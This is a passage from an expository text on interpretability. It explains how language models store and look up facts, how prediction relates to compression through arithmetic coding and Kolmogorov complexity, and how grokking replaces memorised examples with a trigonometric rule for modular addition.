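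Attention heads in the first two layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The next five feed-forward layers turn this sum into a vector that represents the athlete's sport. A head in layer 16 then attends from the end of the prompt to "Jordan" and copies the sport into the prediction.

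The team tested this account by simplifying the model. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name and all attention after the first two layers. With the feed-forward layers that remained, accuracy still reached 94%, or 85% when the classifier was applied right after the five lookup layers. Guessing would give 33%. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, before it reaches the question.

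Models recall other facts in a similar way. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early feed-forward layers added many of the subject's attributes at its last token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Information about the relation, such as ownership, reached the end of the prompt first, and information about the subject followed in higher layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports the same order in four architectures.

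Attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of the predictions that Geva and colleagues examined. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms can each add to the score of the right attribute. When a model names Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, one mechanism might raise the scores of all sports and another the scores of everything connected with Jordan, so basketball gains from both.

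### Inside the lookup

The DeepMind team could not explain how the five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, map a name to a sport. A separate Google DeepMind post describes the two hypotheses the team tested.

Under the first hypothesis, each neuron responds to the full names of several athletes and adds all the model's stored facts about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but such errors would cancel out over many neurons. This hypothesis predicts that the layers work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. It also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, but for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost uncorrelated, except between two facts whose answers were years.

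On the second hypothesis, the first few layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the result. The early layers did partly break up the sum of first name and surname. But if they only scrambled names, a probe should not have been able to find the sport in their output. Instead, its accuracy started at about 50%, because some name tokens are associated with a sport, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer.

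One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was more active for baseball players, and replacing its activation with its average raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

In another post, Google DeepMind argues that this failure was to be expected. Researchers who explain an algorithm as a circuit look for intermediate results that apply to many inputs and help determine the output, such as the carried digit in addition. In a pure memorisation task, known examples do not help with new ones, beyond showing which answers are common. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't tell us which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If many athletes shared an intermediate property that helped determine their team, the network could use it to make better guesses about new athletes, and the task would no longer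 be pure memorisation.

The intermediate activations can therefore represent only irrelevant properties, such as having the first name George, or arbitrary mixtures, such as "three times LeBron James plus one times Aaron Judge". We can describe each neuron as a table of its outputs for all athletes, and the network as a sum of these tables, but no shorter description is available.

This argument seems right for a single attribute, but a person's identity can be a useful intermediate step when a model stores many facts about them. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one entity. The neuron they found for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of the name. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall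 about Donald Trump stayed above 99%. Of 200 popular entities, 131 had a neuron with such a selective effect.

They also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. The right answer was then among the model's top five tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. Such neurons give the lookup an interpretable middle step, in which different spellings of a name activate one neuron for the person, and the model uses that neuron to retrieve many facts about them. But the evidence was weaker in the other six models, and the DeepMind team's test of facts about Jordan is evidence against such a step in Pythia.

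*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models often store more facts than they have neurons, in which case each fact cannot have its own neuron. It recommends studying features instead, which are directions spread over many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a "Michael Jordan" feature activates and the weights leading from it add the associated facts. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that single neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained network.

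### Facts that share structure

The argument about memorisation does not apply to facts that predict one another. Suppose a model has to learn the country and main language of 1,000 cities, with 50 countries and 30 languages. Storing both facts for every city takes about 10,600 bits. Storing each city's country and one language per country takes about 5,900 bits. The country is then a useful intermediate result, so we should expect to find it in the activations. Montreal would still need its own entry, because the rule for Canada would give English. The DeepMind team calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb, and compares them to English plurals, where most nouns take an "s" but the plural of "child" has to be memorised.

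The Dallas experiment in the first section fits this prediction only in part. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate result, but it also had a second, more direct route to Austin, so it had not reduced the two facts to a single chain.

Attempts to edit facts have also had mixed results. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, describe a test in which researchers edit a model to say that Watts Humphrey attended Harvard rather than Trinity College. If the model works out the city from the university, it should then say that Humphrey studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Edits carried over to rephrased questions about 90% of the time, but to consequences like this one only about 50% of the time. The model may have stored Dublin separately, or the edit may have changed only which words follow the name.

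### Are the facts really in these layers?

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They applied a method that others had used to find neurons for facts, and found two neurons in the older model BERT that control grammatical number, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". They also found that an edited fact often doesn't hold when the statement is reversed. A model edited to produce the statement that the capital of Canada is Rome may not produce the statement that Rome is the capital of Canada.

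That is a good reason not to call the stored associations knowledge, but it does not refute the key-value reading, because a key-value memory works in one direction. The matrix in the example above returns a sport when given an athlete, but nothing in its construction makes it do the reverse.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, based on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. The supposed knowledge neurons there were largely the same for unrelated facts, and eight of them appeared in at least 16 of 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons evidently did not store the facts, but the result covers only the final layer, whereas the lookup in Pythia happens near the beginning of the model.

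The roles of feed-forward and attention layers may also vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers matter more in models based on Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, unless the early attention layers mainly assemble the name, as they do in Pythia. But attention heads can store facts too. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that the heads extracting an attribute often stored subject-to-attribute mappings in their own weights.

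The strongest evidence that transformers can store facts without feed-forward layers comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). With enough repetition in training, models without these layers stored almost as many facts per parameter as models with them. The key-value reading therefore describes where many trained models store facts, but a transformer can also store them elsewhere.

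### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer chosen at random, and a city of work that followed from the employer. Choosing among 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns takes

$$\log_2(67{,}200\times200\times300\times100\times263\times2)\approx 48\ \text{bits}$$

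per person, not counting the name. The city of work adds nothing for each person, because a single list of 263 employers and their cities covers everyone.

When each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, in varied wordings, models stored about 2 bits per parameter across different depths, widths and kinds of data. This is less than the 3.6 bits per parameter measured with random strings, but the models could also use these facts to answer questions. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

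When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at the same number of occurrences. Placing a special token before each useful passage reduced this loss to a factor of two. The token works like the name of a reliable website, and the models learned to prioritize storing the text after it without explicit instruction.

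If a model's capacity to store facts grows with its size, we can estimate its size from how many factual questions it answers correctly. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, for example about the founding years of journals and bridges or the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Larger models answer more of the obscure questions because they can store facts that occur less often in the training data.

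The estimates are coarse, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimated size to three times that size, and they are too low for models that refuse to answer. Li also removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes accuracy track size more closely.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights was a better predictor of accuracy than the number used for each token. We would expect this if each fact takes up space even when the model isn't using it.

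Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not recall measurably more rare facts than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that performance per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill into fewer weights, but the founding year of an obscure journal can't be derived from anything else the model has learned, so storing it takes about 9 bits regardless of how good the training is.

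## Compression: what good prediction implies about the inside of a model

Most text is partly predictable because grammar, topic and known facts limit what can come next. A model that captures these regularities gives the right tokens higher probabilities, which allows the text to be compressed into a smaller file. Some researchers conclude from this that a good language model must contain something like programs. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact, but the conclusion about programs needs further premises.

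### Turning probabilities into bits

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any next-symbol predictor into a compressor. Suppose the alphabet has only the letters e, h and t, and the message is "the". The sender and receiver have the same model and start with the interval from 0 to 1. They divide it among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities, keep the part for the letter that occurs, and divide that part again for the next letter.

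| Letter sent | Probabilities of e, h, t | Interval kept | Bits for this letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 |
| h | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.32 |
| e | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 1.00 |

The sender now needs bits that identify the last interval. Binary fractions whose digits after the point start with 101 run from 0.625 up to 0.75, which is inside that interval, so 101 is the compressed message. The receiver repeats the divisions with the same model and sees that these numbers fall in the part for t, then h, then e.

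The final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, the probability that the model gave to the whole message. Each bit halves the range of possible numbers, so it takes about $-\log_2 0.2=2.32$ bits to single out an interval of that width. For a text of $N$ tokens, the code length is

$$-\log_2\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits to the entire message, however long it is. A model that gave all three letters equal probabilities would need 4.75 bits for "the" before rounding.

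The sum on the right is the training loss from the first section, multiplied by the number of tokens and expressed in bits. Researchers can therefore calculate a model's compression rate from its loss without building an encoder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out.

The loss has a floor. If text follows a distribution $P$ and the model predicts $Q$, the average code length is

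$$H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The first term, the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second is the number of extra bits caused by the model's wrong probabilities, and it is zero only if $Q$ equals $P$. Training on an unlimited supply of new text can reduce only the second term.

### Counting the weights

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this method to a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Only the second column of figures includes the model's weights, at two bytes each. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. The small transformer learned only from the first tenth of the Wikipedia file.

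| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with weights | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

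Llama 2 shrinks the Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its size, but a receiver without the model would also need its weights, which take up 14 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed version is about 14 times the size of the original. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, counts the size of the decompression program for this reason. The contest's record was about 11.5% by early 2023, and Llama 2 beats it only if the weights are left out.

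The comparison depends on how much text is compressed. Llama 2 saves 23.4 percentage points more than gzip, so at that rate its extra savings would equal the size of its weights after about 60 gigabytes of text. Developers train models on far more text than that. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes, less than 0.03% of that amount.

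Memorisation may explain part of the large models' success on Wikipedia, since Chinchilla's training data included it. But memorised text can hardly explain why Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, also compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even lower compression rates, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the statistics of each 2,048-byte piece as it processes it.

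The small transformer gives even clearer evidence that models don't just store whole texts. Its weights take up 6.4 megabytes and about 90% of the file was new to it, yet it compressed the file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the weights. It must have learned regularities that carry over to new articles. Those regularities did not extend to the images and speech, which more than doubled in size when the model compressed them.

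*Information Capacity* (2025) rates open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they need. Larger models compress better but need more computation, and models of different sizes from the same series get similar ratings. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly halved the compressed size of chatbot-written text in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) by adding small adapters trained on particular subject areas. The receiver needs the adapters too, so this also moves information from the message into the shared model.

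### Two ways to send a model

Adding the size of the weights to the size of the compressed data gives a two-part code:

$$L_{\text{two-part}}=L(\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the weights. By this measure, most large neural networks compress only enormous datasets.

A prequential code avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. Both then train on that batch, which gives them identical weights, and use the improved network for the next batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained model.

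*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared such codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. Without a model, each label takes $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits, so the full set takes 199,000 bits. In a two-part code, the weights alone took more than 8.6 million bits, and methods for shrinking trained networks still left more than 400,000. The best prequential code took 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 bits per label, and its network classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

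The two codes give different lengths because a two-part code includes every digit of every weight, although many other settings of the weights would give nearly the same predictions. A prequential code includes only the bits needed to correct the network's predictions while it is learning. To decode it, the receiver has to repeat the entire training run, which is why Delétang and colleagues did not use prequential coding.

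The prequential code also gives an estimate of how much information the weights contain. We add up the loss on each batch before the network trains on it, and subtract what the finished model would need for the same data:

$$I\approx\sum_i\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(t_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{final}}(t_i)}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's prediction at step $i$; the notation omits the earlier tokens. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

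Suppose a model with 10 million weights trains once on 10 million tokens. During training, it encodes the first million tokens at an average of 8 bits each and the rest at 5, so the prequential code is 53 million bits long. The finished model would encode the same text at 4 bits per token, or 40 million bits in total. The weights therefore contain about 13 million bits of information, although storing the weights at 16 bits each would take 160 million.

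Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the prequential estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. In their alternative, a student network learns from synthetic text produced by a teacher network, and the code contains only the bits needed to correct for the difference between the two networks' predictions. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than this one, but the two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order.

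### A lossless code and a blurry copy

Arithmetic coding is lossless, so a receiver with both the model and the compressed file can recover the original exactly. Llama 2's compressed file for the Wikipedia text is 89 megabytes and contains whatever the model could not predict. Without that file, the weights can still generate plausible text, but they do not determine the original text.

Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, claims instead that the weights are themselves the compressed file and that the compression is lossy. Chiang imagines someone who is about to lose access to the internet and can store only 1% of the web's text. A program that stores statistical regularities could preserve much of the content but not the wording. It would answer questions with reconstructions, some of them wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

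Chiang compares such errors to a fault in a Xerox photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on which three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. The numbers were readable, so nothing in the copy showed that two of them were wrong.

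Model sizes support this comparison. The weights of Llama 3 8B are about 3,750 times smaller than its training text, so the compression must lose much more information than in Chiang's example. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also supports Chiang's explanation of made-up answers. The researchers trained models on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Each model failed to learn facts about people who appeared less often than a certain threshold and made up answers instead, even if it had encountered those people many times. Larger models had lower thresholds.

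However, the comparison is wrong about exact wording. Chiang writes that "you'll never get an exact match", but Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, as the section on storing sequences describes. Models reproduce text accurately where the training data repeats it, and loosely or not at all elsewhere. A blurry copy of the web would also be of little use for compressing photographs or speech. Chinchilla does this well, which requires a procedure that works on new data.

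Chiang proposes that the comparison no longer applies if models produce text good enough to train new models. Current models pass this test at least in part, since Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic data improved models' capabilities. The test is not decisive, because developers can filter or check synthetic text before using it, and this filtering itself adds information.

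For many purposes, losing the exact wording does not matter. Rinberg and colleagues had models rewrite their answers briefly, then compressed the results to about 3% of the original size. In another experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku, generated ten yes-or-no questions for the larger Claude Opus and used the replies to revise its answers. On some standard benchmarks, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus had got right.

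Ten bits are enough only because Haiku already contains most of what it needs. Opus's replies also helped less than these figures suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23.3% of such errors with Opus's replies and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better when it answered its own questions. As with Llama 2's 8.9%, a short message does not show that its content is simple, because the receiver's model may supply most of that content.

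### From short codes to programs

Chiang also imagines a file containing a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, rather than store a blurry copy of the examples. The program could also solve problems that are not in the file.

In a file of a million sums of two random numbers below 100,000, each pair of numbers takes about 33 bits and each stored answer takes up to 18. A calculator program of a few thousand bits can replace all the answers, which shrinks the file from about 51 million bits to about 33 million. No program can shorten the pairs, because the numbers are random.

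Generalised to language models, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training shortens the code for the training data.
2. The shortest code for data that follows rules is a program that applies those rules.
3. Therefore, a model that predicts such data well contains such programs.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the second premise precise. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops:

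$$K(x)=\min\{|p|:U(p)=x\}$$

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a fixed universal computer $U$. Choosing a different $U$ changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of $n$ bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. No algorithm can calculate $K(x)$ for every string.

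In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor combines the predictions of all programs, giving a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$:

$$S(x)=\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that program $q$ gives to the string. Suppose a 5-bit program predicts fair coin flips and a 10-bit program predicts strict alternation between 0 and 1. The coin program starts with 32 times the weight of the alternating program. Each bit of an alternating string halves the coin program's weight and leaves the alternating program's weight unchanged. After 5 bits the two weights are equal, and after 15 the alternating program has 1,024 times the weight of the coin program.

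Since $S(x)$ is at least as large as any one of its terms, we get a guarantee for every program $q$:

$$-\log_2 S(x)\le-\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

If a 10,000-bit program predicts a text well, Solomonoff's predictor encodes the whole text in at most 10,000 more bits than that program would, or 0.01 more bits per token over a million tokens. This holds for any text, whatever its source. But the predictor is uncomputable, and even restricted versions take exponential time.

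Pan and colleagues describe language models as practical approximations of such an ideal compressor. A stronger version, the program synthesis hypothesis, holds that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. "Program" here means a solution built from simple parts, each of which operates on only a few inputs. Supporters point to small networks, examined in a later section, that first memorise sums and later switch to a general rule. The hypothesis is common among researchers at leading AI companies but is not generally accepted in the field.

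### Objections to the argument

The first premise leaves out the part of the code that describes the model. The training loss measures only the encoded length of the data given the model, so it does not penalise a network for storing a million answers, even though a rule for calculating them would take far fewer bits to describe.

Training on new text partly favors learning rules over storing examples. If each token is new when the model predicts it, the total loss over training is the length of a prequential code, which covers the model as well as the data. Storing the answers to earlier addition problems does not lower the loss on new ones, but learning a rule for addition does. However, each step of gradient descent lowers only the current loss, not the total over training, and storage also helps predict text that recurs, such as a popular novel.

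Researchers can also include the length of the model's description in the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops such objectives for transformers. The objectives approach the best possible compression as the available resources grow, but they are hard to optimise in practice. Blier and Ollivier had similar difficulty with variational methods, which minimise a description length directly. On MNIST, these methods produced a code of 22,200 bits, more than five times as long as the prequential code from ordinary training.

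The second premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because a lookup table is also a program. For the founding years of journals, the shortest program is essentially a list of journals and years. Pan and colleagues use Kolmogorov's structure function, the shortest code for the data $X$ that a model of at most $\alpha$ bits can achieve:

$$h_X(\alpha)=\min_M\{-\log_2 P_M(X):K(P_M)\le\alpha\}$$

On this account, a small model should capture grammar first, because grammar affects every sentence. A larger model can add common facts and then rarer ones, so the argument gives no reason to expect a model to learn only rules.

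Even when a short program exists, gradient descent may not find it. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its state and its two neighbours' states. The researchers trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps for three rules, which take about the same number of bits to write down.

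The model quickly learned rule 15, which produces a regular pattern. On rule 54, its loss kept falling slowly as it learned more structure. On rule 30 it made no progress, although a few lines of code would predict the outcome perfectly. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a transformer learned to predict the result. The first model evidently failed because it had to learn to apply the rule 48 times, not because the rule was too complex.

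Cryptography shows that this problem is general. A good pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string with low Kolmogorov complexity. If such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell these strings from random ones, so no efficient learner can compress them much.

A more modest version of the argument survives if we compare only programs that run within a fixed amount of computing time. Finzi and colleagues define the structure in data this way, as the length of the program $P$ that minimises

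$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among all programs that finish in time. This program may be quite unlike the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules for single cells give rise to "gliders", patterns that move across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell, while a limited one would do better to learn how gliders behave. We should therefore expect good models to contain useful shortcuts as well as exact rules.

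The conclusion also depends on what counts as predicting well. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that cannot carry digits needs 3 extra bits to encode each answer. Its average loss rises by only 0.00003 bits per token, too little to notice. But over 15 trillion tokens, the extra bits total 450 million, far more than the length of a program for addition. The shortest code for the whole dataset would therefore include the rule, but a low average loss is not evidence that a particular model has learned it.

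A compressor does not need learned rules to predict text. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) notes that every lossless compressor implicitly defines a probability model. If adding "e" to a text makes the compressed file 2 bits longer and adding "q" makes it 6 bits longer, the compressor's model gives "e" 16 times the probability of "q". Gzip therefore also predicts text, though it works mainly by replacing strings with references to earlier copies.

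Delétang and colleagues used gzip to continue a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and got gibberish such as "thformp0iufoof". Chinchilla 70B continued the same article with grammatical sentences about peers and their titles. The comparison is a little unfair to gzip, because they chose the continuation one byte at a time, while gzip saves space by matching longer strings.

But the amount of compression matters. gzip reduced the Wikipedia file to 32.3% of its original size, while the small transformer reduced it to 17.7%, counting the model's weights, so the transformer captured regularities that gzip misses. These could be rules of grammar or statistics about which words tend to occur together, and we can't tell which from the compression rate.

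## When training replaces stored examples with general rules

In small networks, researchers can distinguish learned rules from stored examples by examining the weights. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, long after it has stopped making mistakes on them, begins to answer unseen examples correctly.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

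The finished network places each number on a circle. It turns the number $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called a frequency, and it does the same for $b$. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
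$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Full turns don't change the position, so the network needs no separate step for starting again at 0. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer $c$ a logit of about

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

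With a modulus of 5 we can work this out by hand. For $k=1$, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The first identity gives $(-0.81)(0.31)-(-0.59)(-0.95)=-0.81$ and the second gives 0.59, which together correspond to 144°, the position of 2. This is correct, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2. The scores of the five possible answers are:

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
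| $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and its neighbours. Extra frequencies matter more at a modulus of 113. With $k=14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112 steps, almost a full turn. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the same wrong answer would score only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

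The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and predictions from the formula alone had a lower loss than the network's own. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

They then examined how the rule had developed, using copies of the network from different points in training. They kept only the five frequencies in the output to test how well the rule worked, then removed them to test how well the network did without it. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised examples without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only after that, while the memorised part was shrinking,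 presumably because the stored answers had been interfering with the rule. The rule had therefore formed gradually. However, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies, so the measures do not predict when a network will generalise.

### Why a rule can displace a table

Once a network answers every training example correctly, the prediction loss gives little reason to replace one method with another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalises large weights:

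$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits give correct answers higher probability, which lowers the first term, but they generally require larger weights, which raise the second. Training therefore favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights.

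A circuit that applies a rule already gives the right answer for any example we add to the training set, so its weights don't need to change. A circuit that stores examples has to change for nearly every new one. Suppose the rule needs 100 units of squared weight, and storage needs 0.1 units per example. Storing 500 examples takes 50 units, which is less than the rule needs. Storing 4,000 takes 400, so training lowers the loss by shifting weight from the stored examples to the rule. The rule and storage need the same squared weight at 1,000 examples, which would be the critical dataset size.

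Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to measure how large a network's weights must be to memorise answers or to compute them with the trigonometric rule. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits. For networks that used the rule, the weight size needed did not depend on the size of the dataset, although it varied a lot between runs.

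The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported before. The first was that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a subset below the critical size. Networks did this in experiments, and their accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop occurred at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory implies, because weight decay penalises both circuits equally per unit of weight. The second effect was a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size, which the theory allows but does not require. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples ended with intermediate accuracy, in one case 83%.

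The difference in efficiency explains why the rule eventually replaces the stored examples. The delay occurs only if the rule is also slower to learn. In a simplified simulation where training strengthened both circuits equally fast, the rule dominated from the beginning.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits. They doubt that realistic models switch so abruptly. Modular addition seems to have only two kinds of solution, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, while spelling, grammar and arithmetic require many circuits that vary in efficiency and learning speed.

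### Running out of room, or losing a race

With ordinary text, limited capacity can have an effect similar to that of weight decay. Morris and colleagues trained models of several sizes on different numbers of 64-token web passages, with duplicates removed. On small sets, the models memorised more as the data grew. Near a model's capacity, more data made predictions on new text worse. Predictions started to improve only when the data exceeded that capacity, at around 100,000 passages, and unintended memorisation then fell. They suggest that predictions may improve because a model that can no longer store passages individually has to share information between them, and the shared information also applies to new text. By the earlier estimate of its capacity, Llama 3 8B was trained on far more data than it could store. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data,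 so their results do not show a single model switching from stored examples to general rules, as happens in grokking.

A network may also learn a rule when it has more than enough capacity to memorise its training examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number $p$, using half of all pairs for training. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For $p=113$, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits if we treat them as random, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Networks well above this size still learned division without first memorising the examples, and grokking began only at even larger sizes.

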